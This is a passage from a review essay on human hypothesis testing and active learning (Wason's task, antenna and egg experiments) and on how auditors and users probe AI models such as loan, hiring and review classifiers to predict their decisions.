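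When the guess and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess as a negative test. That is 9 times as likely when p is 10%, and 99 times when p is 1%. When p is above 50%, a negative test is more likely to refute the guess. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate uncommon things, such as a disease, and that their guesses tend to cover about as many cases as the true rule. If so, positive testing would be a sensible habit, even for people who had never thought about why.

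The argument fails for Wason's task because the guess is much narrower than the rule. The rule, "increasing", covers a sixth of all sets of three numbers, while the guess, "increasing by two", covers almost none. Every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so positive tests never refute the guess, while random negative tests refute it about one time in six. The calculation also depends on the auditor drawing positive tests at random from everyone the guess covers, not just from one familiar district.

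An auditor can also use records of past decisions to discover that a guess is too narrow, by checking whether it covers people the model is known to have refused. In the example above, the guess misses 50 of the 100 people refused, so each file has a 0.5 chance of refuting it. This check finds the same errors as negative tests, at nine times the rate. An auditor with only query access would have to rely on complaints or volunteers' letters, which may not represent everyone refused.

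Noise doesn't change the comparison much. If the model in the example gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, a random negative test will contradict the auditor's guess about 10% of the time, but nearly half of those contradictions will be mistakes by the model. Klayman and Ha advise choosing the kind of test whose chance of contradicting the guess most exceeds the error rate that even the best rule would have. In this example that is still the positive test, which exceeds that rate by nine times as much as the negative test does, the same factor as without noise.

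The two kinds of test also find different mistakes. Positive tests find people the auditor wrongly expected the model to refuse, and negative tests find refusals the auditor missed. Klayman and Ha say a personnel director who wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should care more about the first kind of mistake. With a serious infectious disease, missing a case is worse than a false alarm. An auditor about to accuse a company in public might reasonably begin with positive tests, but those alone won't find everyone the model harms.

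### An auditor whose suspicion is too narrow

In an invented example, a model screens job applications and marks down anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. An auditor has heard complaints from mothers and suspects that the model penalises women who took a long maternity break. The auditor submits 100 CVs from such women, and the model marks down every one.

The auditor then submits the same CVs with the break removed, and the scores recover. This control does not show whether the maternity leave or the employment gap lowered the scores, because it removes both together. A man's CV with continuous employment has the same problem. The auditor's rule is wrong, although some 200 results are now consistent with it.

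A more useful negative test keeps the gap but changes the reason for it, for example to a man's 18 months of illness. The model marks this CV down too, which shows that the suspicion was too narrow. Wason recommended this kind of test, in which a case resembles the earlier successes but breaks the rule being tested. The auditor can also discover the problem without first thinking of the right alternative, by testing random CVs from outside the suspected group. If women with long maternity breaks make up 5% of applicants and people with any long gap make up 20%, each of these CVs has a 16% chance of being marked down because of a gap. Ten of them would have about an 82% chance of exposing the problem, which testing another hundred CVs from women with long maternity breaks could not do.

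The auditor was right that the model penalises these mothers. But if a developer fixed the model only for maternity breaks, it would still penalise people who took breaks because they were ill or caring for a parent.

Number puzzles cannot show how often real auditors make this mistake. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) relate Wason's task to how people understand rules learned by machines. They say that their review transfers results from psychology and that experiments on machine learning itself are still needed.

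### What helped people find the rule

Telling people to propose cases that they expect to break the rule has had mixed results. Gorman and colleagues gave participants this instruction. According to Branchini and colleagues, it helped in a card game but not in the original number task.

Changing the labels worked better. Tweney and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with two invented categories, DAX for increasing numbers and MED for everything else, and asked participants to find the rule for each. Klayman and Ha report that participants succeeded much more often, even though they made fewer negative tests than usual. Participants made positive tests of their guesses about both categories, and any set they expected to be MED was also one that their DAX guess excluded.

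The benefit of this version depends heavily on the examples people start with. Gale and Ball gave participants 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX and one example of MED. About 75% found the rule when the MED example was 6, 4, 2, but only about 34% did with 9, 8, 1 and about 20% with 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in its direction, so it nearly gives away the rule. An auditor could get similar help from two near-identical applicants with different outcomes, but somebody would have to find that pair.

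Branchini and colleagues tried a method that requires no such hint. They divided 180 people into three groups of 60. One group learned to list the properties of the starting example, write down the opposite of each and use the opposites to make new sets. A second learned to list the properties and use them unchanged. The third had no training. Both training procedures used shapes as the example to avoid mentioning anything relevant to the numbers. Everyone then had three chances to name the rule.

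In the group that used opposites, 47 people (78%) found the rule, compared with 23 (38%) in the group that only listed properties and 22 (37%) in the untrained group. The advantage came at the first announcement. People in the opposites group also tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group, although those who found the rule took longer to find it. That would suit an auditor who can make only a few queries but has plenty of time.

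The method resembles changing one answer at a time on an approved loan application. The numbers 2, 4, 6 are even, evenly spaced and ascending. Trying 1, 3, 5 shows that the numbers don't have to be even, 2, 4, 10 shows that the spacing doesn't matter, and 6, 4, 2 shows that the direction does. Three tests are enough because the rule depends on a single property with an obvious opposite. Branchini and colleagues found that the group trained on opposites stood out for trying descending numbers, the change that reveals this rule. The method would probably help less in finding the postal district that the loan model excludes, because a district has hundreds of alternatives and no opposite. Like changing one answer at a time, it would also have trouble with features that interact.

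### Which questions people find useful

People may choose tests by how useful they expect the answer to be, rather than simply trying to confirm their guesses. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) tested several measures of usefulness, including information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty), probability gain (the expected increase in the chance of guessing correctly), and the expected change in belief, which Klayman and Ha had used in their analysis.

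In Nelson and colleagues' first experiment, 129 students learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species, with feedback after every guess. Once a student almost always made the best possible guess, the program hid the features that distinguished the species. In each of the next 101 trials, the student could uncover only one feature before guessing. The researchers had used a computer search to find frequencies for which the measures differed strongly on which feature was best to uncover.

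In one condition, 70% of the plankton belonged to species A. One form of the first feature occurred in 57% of species A and never in species B, so uncovering this feature identifies 40% of all specimens as A with certainty. But the student would have guessed A for these anyway, and the odds for the remaining specimens are about even, so accuracy stays at 70%. One form of the second feature occurred in 24% of species B and never in species A. It identifies only 7% of specimens with certainty, but the student would have wrongly guessed A for all of them, so accuracy rises to 77%. The first feature has about twice the information gain of the second (0.28 bits against 0.135) but no probability gain.

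When the students had learned the frequencies from experience, probability gain explained their choices better than the other measures did. They chose differently when they got the same frequencies as written statistics, so results from one format may not carry over to the other. In a further experiment, the preference for probability gain was robust.

This preference suits an auditor who wants high simulation accuracy on ordinary cases. It is less suited to finding rare exceptions, such as the loan model's excluded district, which barely affect accuracy. Applying this finding to auditors is an extrapolation, because the students chose which feature of a given specimen to see and did not have to invent specimens or discover an unknown rule.

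### Bold and cautious queries in a simulated learner

*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) compared a cautious way to choose probes, making only positive tests, with a bold one, choosing whatever has the highest information gain. The study had no human participants. The learner was a program that had to find a rule about the whole numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote candidate rules as short pieces of code. The program discarded any that conflicted with the answers so far and assigned probabilities to the rest.

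The program chose its next number in one of three ways: the number with the highest estimated information gain, a number that fit its leading rule, or a random number it had not yet tried. For each of 12 rules at three levels of difficulty, Chari and Pattanaik counted the queries the program made before it settled on an answer, up to a limit of 50.

| Rules | Highest information gain | Positive tests | Random numbers |
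|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy, e.g. odd numbers | 3 to 8 queries | 2 to 6 queries | 2 to 5 queries |
| Four medium, e.g. multiples of 3 or 7 | 4 to 17 queries | 7 to 35 queries, one unfinished | 7 to 21 queries |
| Four hard, e.g. digits that sum to less than 8 | Two finished, in 31 and 43 queries | None finished | One finished, in 41 queries |

Positive tests did better than tests chosen for information gain on all four easy rules. Chari and Pattanaik's explanation is that the most informative queries eliminated most of the candidate hypotheses, so the language model had to propose new ones to fit an awkward set of answers, and did so badly. They suggest that people may have similar trouble thinking up new hypotheses, in which case "confirmation bias" could be a reasonable adaptation.

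Positive tests can correct a learner, as they did in a run where the true rule was "multiples of 4". The program's leading rule was "powers of 2", so it tried 1, which is a power of 2. The answer was "no", and the program switched to the correct rule. But when the true rule was "multiples of 3 or 7", the program never reached an answer within 50 queries using positive tests. Chari and Pattanaik say that with rules of this kind the program tended to commit to a stricter rule than the true one, as Wason's students had done.

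The results for random numbers weaken the case for positive testing as an adaptation. Positive tests did not beat random numbers on any of the 12 rules, and they did worse on six. If the aim was to avoid giving the language model difficult sets of answers, picking numbers at random did that at least as well. The study gives a single count for each rule and method, without showing how much the counts vary between runs, so small differences such as five queries against six mean little. Information gain had a clear advantage on some of the harder rules, but the program chose those queries by calculating over many candidate rules at once, which few people could do in their heads.

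## Choosing examples against being given them: laboratory comparisons

Everyone in Wason's experiment made up their own sets of numbers, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have learned more from sets somebody else picked. Testing that requires a comparison group that is given examples instead of choosing them. In the experiments that have included such a group, the participants were mostly students, and they probed a simple rule in a computer program rather than a trained model.

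### One threshold and 45 queries

Castro and colleagues compared people's performance with the theoretical bounds for bisecting and random probes. They told 33 university students that some alien eggs hatch into snakes and others into birds. The eggs were shapes on a screen that varied continuously from spiky (0) to smooth (1). Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth eggs mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the likelier animal changed. This is the same problem as finding the loan model's income threshold. The students knew that the eggs varied along a single dimension and that there could be exceptions to the pattern.

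Fourteen students chose each egg themselves, scrolling through the shapes and clicking to hatch one. Thirteen saw eggs that the computer drew at random. The other six saw eggs that a bisection algorithm for noisy answers picked. Everyone did five sessions of 45 eggs. Each session had a new threshold and a different chance of a wrong answer, from 0 to 40%. After every third egg, the students adjusted a shape to show where they now thought the threshold was.

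At low noise, the choosers soon made better guesses than the random group and kept their lead to the end of the session. The lead shrank as the noise rose and disappeared at 40% noise.

Castro and colleagues also measured how fast error fell among the students who chose their own examples. If the error after n queries is proportional to e^(−λn), it halves every 0.693/λ queries. The table compares these students' λ with the λ in the theoretical bound.

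| Chance of a wrong answer | λ, students | λ, bound | Queries to halve the error, students | Queries to halve the error, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.347 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.166 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 19 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 23 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 140 | about 140 |

The comparison in the first row favors the students, because without noise plain bisection halves the largest possible error with every query, not every second one. The random group also did worse than theory allows. Its error should have shrunk roughly in proportion to 1/n, but it shrank more slowly, and at noise levels of 10% and 20% the trend was not distinguishable from no improvement. So the people who chose their examples outperformed a group that learned very little from the examples it was given.

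### Why the students' error fell so slowly

One possible cause is the limit of people's eyesight, since the smallest difference in shape that people could notice in a pilot study was about 0.06 of the scale. Four bisecting queries narrow the range to a sixteenth of the scale, or 0.0625, so after the fourth egg even a perfect chooser with ordinary vision would see almost no difference between the remaining options. A line fitted to all 45 queries would then be nearly flat. This might explain why, in the table, the students' error fell more slowly without noise than with 5% or 10% noise.

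But if a student reached the visual limit after four eggs, the error would drop steeply and then level off, whereas Castro and colleagues report that the logarithm of the error fell in a straight line. At the noise-free rate, the error falls by a factor of four over a session, so a student who began at 0.22, the average error from always guessing the middle of the scale, would finish at about 0.05. The students therefore probably got close to the visual limit but took most of the session to do so. The oddity may also be due to chance, since Castro and colleagues give no margins of error for the constants.

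The lost advantage at 40% noise is weak evidence about people, because even an ideal chooser had little to gain. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits of information, so 45 answers carry at most 1.3 bits, enough to narrow the scale to about two-fifths of its length. The match between the students' λ and the theoretical one at this noise level also means little, because after 45 queries the bound still allows an error of 1.6 on a scale of length 1. The result at 20% noise is more informative, because the students needed 23 queries to halve their error even though the 45 answers carried up to 12.5 bits in total.

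The groups were also small, with 13 and 14 people. At that size, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. A modest benefit from choosing examples could easily have gone undetected in the noisier sessions.

At high noise, the six students who saw the algorithm's eggs guessed much better than those who chose their own. But almost all of the six had noticed that the algorithm's eggs closed in on the threshold, and they placed their guess at or near the latest one. Castro and colleagues therefore leave open whether an algorithm's choices can help people learn. Copying worked because the last egg was practically the answer, which would not be true for a rule with several parts.

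### Choosers and their yoked partners

An algorithm's probes differ from a person's, so the results from the six students cannot show what choosing itself contributes. Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, tested this with yoked partners. They told 180 students that circles with a line through the middle were television antennas, and that each antenna received one of two channels. The circles varied in size and the lines in angle. The channel depended on only one of these features for half the students and on both for the rest, in which case the boundary between the channels ran diagonally across a chart of size against angle. The students knew that the answers were sometimes wrong.

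Students in one group designed their own antennas. Each student in a second group saw the antennas that a student in the first group had designed, in the same order. A third group saw antennas that the computer drew at random from a cluster for each channel. All the students completed eight rounds. In each round they saw 16 examples, then classified 32 test antennas from across the whole range of sizes and angles.

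The choosers classified more antennas correctly than either of the other groups, whichever kind of rule they had to learn. Their partners saw exactly the same examples but did no better than the random group, so good examples alone don't explain the choosers' success.

The choosers who designed antennas closer to the true boundary scored higher. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.42 for one-feature rules and −0.80 for combined rules. Seeing these well-placed examples did not help the partners. With one-feature rules, the partners who saw the best-placed examples were among the worst performers, though this trend was not quite statistically significant.

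Two other research groups have since found the same gap. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank recruited people online and found that choosers did better than both yoked partners and a random group within two rounds. In *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?*, Stanciu and Fiser (2024) tested 40 pairs of adults in Budapest, and the choosers did better than their partners with both kinds of rule.

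Extra time and attention could account for some of the choosers' lead over partners who had the same data. In Budapest, choosers spent an average of 44 minutes on the learning task and their partners 21. A chooser watches the antenna change while adjusting it and has to decide when to stop, whereas the partners in the 2010 experiment saw each antenna for a quarter of a second before its channel appeared. Markant and Gureckis considered giving the partners similar adjusting work, but in a pilot it made learning much harder for them.

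### Why one set of examples can teach two people different amounts

Markant and Gureckis proposed another explanation in 2014, hypothesis-dependent sampling bias: choosers pick examples that test their own ideas, which may differ from their partners' ideas.

The 2010 data fit this explanation. Markant and Gureckis used each student's test answers to estimate where that student thought the boundary was, then measured how far the next round's examples were from it. The examples were closer to this estimated boundary for choosers than for partners, and in each of these groups, people with closer examples scored higher. But cause and effect are hard to separate. A partner who works out the true rule will automatically have a boundary near the chooser's examples, since many of those examples lie near the true boundary.

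Markant and Gureckis also simulated a learner that keeps one candidate rule in mind, remembers only the last four examples and tends to switch when another rule fits them better. To reproduce the advantage of people who chose their own examples, they let the simulated choosers keep five candidate rules in mind, on the idea that choosing makes people think about more alternatives. This raised accuracy for one-feature rules but not for combined rules, although the real choosers had an advantage on both.

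### Rules that combine two features

People who chose their own examples averaged only about 75% correct when they had to learn a rule that combined two features. Stanciu and Fiser point out that people can reach that score by using one feature and ignoring the other.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the difficulty to a strong preference for one-feature rules, which also makes people's queries less useful. Suppose size and angle both run from 0 to 1 and the true boundary is a diagonal from corner to corner. Antennas drawn at random are 0.24 from it on average. A student who thinks the channel changes at a size of 0.5 will sensibly design antennas of about that size, since they would lie on or near the boundary if the student were right. But if their angles vary over the whole range, these antennas are 0.18 from the diagonal on average, only a quarter closer than random ones.

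The students' queries followed this pattern. In the 2010 experiment, choosers learning one-feature rules picked antennas closer to the boundary than random ones by the second round, but those learning combined rules took until about the sixth. In Budapest, choosers learning combined rules never got reliably closer to the boundary than random selection. Choosing still seems to have helped them give up the simple rule. By the end, 85% of them classified antennas using both features, while a one-feature rule better described how 65% of their partners classified them.

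It is less certain whether the choosers' lead over other learners also shrinks with combined rules. The lead was about the same for both kinds of rule in the 2010 and Budapest experiments, although in 2010 it narrowed in the later rounds with combined rules. MacDonald and Frank, who found a benefit for combined rules in their own experiment, say the 2014 experiment found none, while Stanciu and Fiser say it found a benefit for both kinds. The safer conclusion is that with combined rules people choose worse examples and end up with less accurate rules, but may still learn more than they would by watching.

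Seeing random examples first can help people choose better ones. MacDonald and Frank had one group see a round of random examples and then choose their own for a round, while another group chose first. The people who saw random examples first improved more and designed antennas closer to the boundary, though the benefit seemed smaller with combined rules. An auditor could similarly read a random sample of a model's decisions before writing any probes.

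### Comparing two possibilities at a time

With two channels, a student who is unsure about an antenna is always unsure between the same two answers. Adding a third channel lets researchers test which kind of uncertainty people prefer to resolve. If the student thinks an antenna is equally likely to receive any of the three channels, its entropy is 1.58 bits. If the student has ruled out one channel and thinks the other two are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A learner who wants the most information should query the first antenna.

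Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015), in *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, ran this version with 60 students. After designing each antenna and before learning its channel, the students rated how likely each of the three channels was. Of the 57 students in the analysis, 32 mostly chose antennas when they were unsure which of two channels was correct. Another 17 preferred antennas that they thought could belong to any of the three, and eight preferred antennas whose channel they could already predict, much as Wason's students did with their positive tests.

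Of the 32 students who compared two channels at a time, 23 reached the target of 34 correct answers out of 36, compared with nine of the 17 who chose antennas they were unsure how to place among all three channels. Markant and colleagues suggest that people split a hard problem into easier ones, as an experimenter does by changing one variable at a time, and that feedback is easier to use when it decides between two options. That may well be right, but students who are learning successfully will also be unsure between just two channels more often. The regions for two channels meet along a line, while all three meet only at a point, so a person who knows roughly where the regions are will find few antennas that could receive any of the three.

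The evidence also depends on the students' own ratings. The researchers had to discard the ratings for about a third of the antennas because at least one rating for each barely differed from the cursor's random starting position.

People also searched locally in a game based on Battleship, though in a different sense. In *Active Learning Strategies in a Spatial Concept Learning Game* (Gureckis and Markant, 2009), six students looked for three hidden rectangles on a 10-by-10 grid, uncovering one square at a time. The students knew the possible shapes and sizes, which left about 564 million arrangements. They lost one point for each square they uncovered and two for each mistake in drawing the rectangles afterwards. They uncovered 34 squares per game on average, of which fewer than two were redundant.

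Gureckis and Markant compared each choice with the saving an ideal learner would have expected from it. The students chose slowly and efficiently when working out the edges of a rectangle they had already hit, but faster and less efficiently when looking for a new one. This matches the theory that, for an exception with edges, the first hit is the hard part and bisection can then find the edges. Six students are too few to say how common the pattern is, and an auditor usually doesn't know that there are exactly three exceptions to find.

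### How the goal changes the choice

The antenna experiments all tested people on classifying new antennas. Karni, Daw and Niv, in *How goals affect information seeking*, told some participants to expect this test and told others that they would have to produce antennas for a given channel. Producing antennas is easier, because people can stick to designs they are sure of. In simulations, the best preparation for classifying was to study examples that fell between two channels, and the best for producing was to study examples whose channel was already fairly certain.

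The choices of the 161 people in the analysis differed by goal in the directions that the simulations favoured. People who expected to classify antennas chose more from between two channels than people who expected to produce antennas. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, so goals explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices. Within each group, people whose choices suited their goal tended to score higher.

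Both groups, however, tended to choose antennas they were already fairly sure about, and did so more as the task went on. This conflicts with Markant and colleagues' finding that people preferred cases where they were unsure between two possibilities. Karni and colleagues think the difference may come from how people reported their beliefs. Their participants marked a point in a triangle, so the three probabilities had to add up to 100%, while the students in the earlier study used three separate scales. Until somebody tests the two formats side by side, it is uncertain whether most people prefer to compare two possibilities.

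An auditor may want to predict a model's decisions, which requires cases near the boundary, or to demonstrate that the model discriminates, which requires cases that will reliably show it. An auditor with the second goal has good reason to keep submitting applicants who are sure to be refused, and may never find out where the refusals stop. Stanciu and Fiser saw a similar shift when their participants had to use at most six examples to teach the rule to an imaginary learner. Many had queried antennas near the boundary while learning a one-feature rule, but as teachers they mostly picked clear-cut cases, which leave the learner to guess where the boundary is.

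### Making a prediction without choosing the data

*Do it yourself*, a 2025 experiment with 95 children aged five to seven, gave the children no choice of examples. They were learning what determines how much water an object displaces when it is fully submerged. Most mistakenly believed at first that weight or material matters, when only size does. All the children saw the same pairs of balls in the same order, followed by the correct answers. Half predicted each answer before seeing it. The other half saw predictions supposedly made by another child and pressed the same button.

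A computer model produced these predictions from each watching child's answers in an earlier test, so that they would resemble the child's own. This deals with the main complaint about ordinary yoked comparisons, which is that the watching partner sees somebody else's hypotheses being tested. The model agreed with about 80% of the predictions that the other half of the children made for themselves, though it learned slightly faster than real children.

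The children who made predictions scored 91% on the final test, compared with 81% for those who watched. On new kinds of problem, they scored 75%, compared with 67%. But they had started slightly ahead, at 45% compared with 41%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The difference on new problems was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers had registered in advance. A two-sided test would give p = 0.08.

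Making a prediction may therefore help people learn even when they have no control over the evidence, though the effect is small and needs to be replicated. Prediction probably doesn't explain all of the choosers' lead in the antenna experiments, where they also spent more time on the task and could pursue their own hypotheses. Auditors could try writing down the output they expect before submitting each probe, which takes little effort. A colleague reading the record of an audit could do the same before looking at each answer.

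### From antennas to AI models

A colleague who reads another auditor's probes, or a regulator who receives a company's test log, is like a yoked partner, who sees only examples that someone else chose. If the antenna results hold for audits, these people will learn less from a good set of probes than the person who chose them did, and letting them submit some of their own should help. The experiments also give some reason to expect that an untrained auditor who suspects a threshold will choose probes closer to it without instruction, but will need many more queries than bisection would.

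The researchers told the students what kind of rule to look for, but auditors of AI models don't have that help. In the egg experiment, the students knew the rule was a single threshold on one dimension, and in the antenna experiments they knew the channel depended on size, angle or both. Even for the loan model, which has only five fields, much of the auditor's work is discovering that postal district matters at all. A chatbot's input has no list of features and no slider for varying them. People had trouble even when a rule combined just two visible features, so the size of the advantage of choosing examples in these tasks is a poor guide to what anyone would gain by probing a large model.

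None of the egg or antenna rules contained a hidden exception either, so the choosers lost nothing by concentrating on the boundary. Suppose the antenna program also switched the channels in a small patch covering 1% of all sizes and angles, far from the boundary. Over eight rounds, 128 antennas drawn evenly from the whole range would have a 72% chance of including at least one from the patch. A chooser who spread the first 16 antennas evenly and then stayed near the boundary would have a 15% chance.

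## Experiments in which people explore a trained model to predict its decisions

Few researchers have tested whether people predict a trained model's decisions better after choosing their own test inputs than after seeing a fixed set. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest comparison, an online experiment with 199 people. About 70% of them said they had little or no knowledge of algorithms.

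### A university admissions model

The model in this experiment sorted applicants to a master's programme into strong accept, weak accept, weak reject and strong reject. It added up weighted scores for 15 attributes, such as test results and grades, and made its decision according to which of four bands the total fell into. The researchers trained it on 100 invented applicants based on a public university's published statistics. Two members of the team had labelled each applicant with a decision by hand.

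Two groups of participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. Two other groups could only scroll through a fixed set of 20 profiles, five for each of the four possible decisions. One group in each pair also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then took a quiz with 12 questions of three types:

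- Three questions hid an attribute's name and asked whether increasing it would help the applicant, hurt or make no difference. People could not answer these from a general belief that, say, higher grades help.
- Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, such as 15 more points on the verbal or the quantitative part of an entrance exam.
- Five asked for the model's decision on a profile, or which of three applicants had the best chance.

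Only the last five measure simulation accuracy in the strict sense, but Cheng and colleagues report only the total score. The table gives each group's average, calculated from their regression results.

| What participants could use | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes on the tool and quiz |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles, workings shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
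| Adjustable profiles, workings hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles, workings shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

When the model's workings were hidden, people who could change the inputs answered 1.76 more questions correctly than people with fixed profiles. Judging by the reported standard errors, this difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.6 questions. Cheng and colleagues give a larger figure, 2.06, but it comes from a regression whose baseline seems to combine the fixed-profile group with the group that saw only a list. They also write that all four tools beat the list, although they do not mark the gain from fixed profiles with hidden workings as significant in their table.

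The scores were still low. If the paper's sample questions are typical, a person who guessed every time would average between 4.25 and 4.67 correct answers, about the same as the group with only a list. People who explored the model without seeing its workings scored about a third of the way from that level to a perfect score, but they answered about one more question correctly than people who saw its workings for fixed profiles.

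Exploring the model also raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about half a point on a seven-point scale. These ratings were not a reliable measure of what people knew, since those with more technical experience also rated their understanding higher but did not score higher on the quiz.

### What else could explain the higher scores

The people who explored with the model's workings hidden spent 70% longer on the task than those with fixed profiles. Everyone could take as much time as they wanted, so they may have spent longer because they had something to try out, but the extra time may also explain part of the gain.

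Participants may also have been able to use the tool during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues describe their time measure as covering use of the interfaces "to answer quiz questions", though elsewhere they say that people explored first and answered afterwards. If the adjustable tool stayed open, a participant could have entered an applicant from the quiz and read off the decision without understanding the model. The average score was 6.9 out of 12, so probably few people did this consistently.

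The experiment had no yoked group, so it cannot separate the effect of choosing profiles from the effect of seeing more useful ones. The adjustable profiles probably were more useful, because two applicants in a random set of 20 tend to differ in many attributes, which makes it hard to tell which attribute changed the decision. Someone who raises a single test score and leaves the other 14 attributes alone can attribute any change in the decision to that score. A fixed set of pairs that differ in one attribute might have taught people just as much, but the experiment did not include such a set.

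The model also suited this kind of probing because it only adds up weighted attributes. Raising a given attribute moves every applicant's total in the same direction, so what a person learns from one applicant holds for the rest. That would not be true of a model whose features interact. Cheng and colleagues did not report how many profiles people tried or which attributes they changed, so the gain from each trial is unknown.

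### Editing hotel reviews to change a verdict

People learned much less from probing in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, where the model's input was free text. The study used two models trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One added up a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT, a 2018 language model that accounts for how words combine. Both were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

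Each of the 173 participants worked through 30 reviews in 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the model's decision, then had up to three minutes to edit the text to reduce the model's confidence in that decision or reverse it. They could watch the output change as they typed. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for instance, but could not change what the review conveyed about the stay. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

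Some groups also saw explanations, in the form of highlighted words, while editing the 20 training reviews. The other 10 reviews were test reviews without explanations, one after every two training reviews. The second column of the table covers all 30 reviews because participants always guessed before seeing any explanation. The last two columns cover only the test reviews.

| Model and explanation in training | Verdicts predicted correctly | Verdicts reversed by editing | Average drop in confidence |
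|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight model, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Word-weight model, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, weights from an imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, the same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

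LIME and integrated gradients are standard methods for scoring how much each word contributed to a model's decision. Neither helped people predict or manipulate BERT's decisions on the test reviews, and no explanation produced a statistically significant improvement in how accurately people predicted either model's decisions.

Every group could edit, so the experiment compares explanations and cannot show what editing added. But the groups without explanations did so poorly that editing can't have taught them much about predicting verdicts. Suppose a person ignores the model's feedback and judges whether each review looks fake. If the person is right 60% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on 58% of reviews (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The groups without explanations scored 57% and 53%. These figures include guesses from the start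 of the session, so they may hide some late improvement.

The researchers trained a word-weight model to imitate BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 more reviews. It matched BERT on 88% of them, so the verdicts were not inherently hard to predict. The researchers then gave one group of participants the 20 words that the model associated most strongly with each verdict. These 40 words made the clearest difference on the test reviews, where the group reversed 32% of verdicts, compared with 12% for the group without explanations.

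Making the list required only BERT's inputs and outputs, so an auditor with black-box access could make it too. A program analysed thousands of reviews that nobody had picked for the purpose, and it found patterns that people had missed while choosing about 200 edits of their own. But the program needed about 60 times as many queries, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach reveals more per query.

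Even with the cue words, people correctly predicted only 56% of verdicts. A few influential words are enough to push a verdict one way, but predicting it requires judging the combined effect of all the words in a review. Participants also had a stronger incentive to reverse a verdict, which earned a 20-cent bonus, than to predict one correctly, which earned 10 cents.

### Interactive tools that brought no clear gain

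In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested whether probing a model helps people spot its wrong predictions. This is a different skill from recovering the model's rule. Someone who knows birds can reject a wrong label without knowing how the model chose it. People may also be able to predict every answer the model gives without knowing which ones are wrong.

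A model identified the species of bird in a photograph and showed similar training images as its explanation. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, had to accept or reject the model's answer. In one condition they saw only this fixed explanation. In the other they could also select which parts of the photograph the model should use, and then see its new answer and explanation.

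Participants judged 72.7% of the names correctly with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Half of the names were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Participants were too trusting with both versions, accepting about 86% of the correct names but rejecting only about 60% of the wrong ones.

Participants tried fewer than two new selections per photograph on average, so the experiment tested only very light probing. With only 18 people, it could also have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

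The model's answers to those few selections may have misled people, since it would be natural to take a consistent answer for a correct one. After redirecting the model, participants rejected its original wrong name 53% of the time when it repeated that name and 65% of the time when it switched to the right one. However, these cases involved different photographs, some of which may have been harder.

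Zhou, Sheng and Howley (2020), in *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm*, tested an interactive explanation of a model that estimates whether a student has mastered a skill. The model starts from the chance that the student already knows the skill. After each answer, it revises the estimate using the chances of a lucky guess, a careless slip and learning from the exercise. The explanation showed these quantities as coloured liquids in vials. In the interactive version, people could choose whether an imaginary student answered correctly and see how the estimate changed. A static version replaced the interactive parts with a few sentences of text.

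The 88 people in the analysis did not learn significantly more from one version than from the other. The static version did better only when Zhou and colleagues accounted for education level. That split the participants into ten groups, seven of which had nine people or fewer, so the result is fragile. The test covered definitions and formulas as well as the model's likely estimates.

The interactive version was a scripted tutorial with a few choices, whereas participants in the admissions experiment could explore freely. The static version also included a written explanation of what people could discover in the interactive one. A good written description may therefore teach people as much as trying things out, but an auditor of an undocumented model has no such description.

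### What people infer from one answer

An auditor has to infer from a chatbot's answers how it would answer questions nobody has asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

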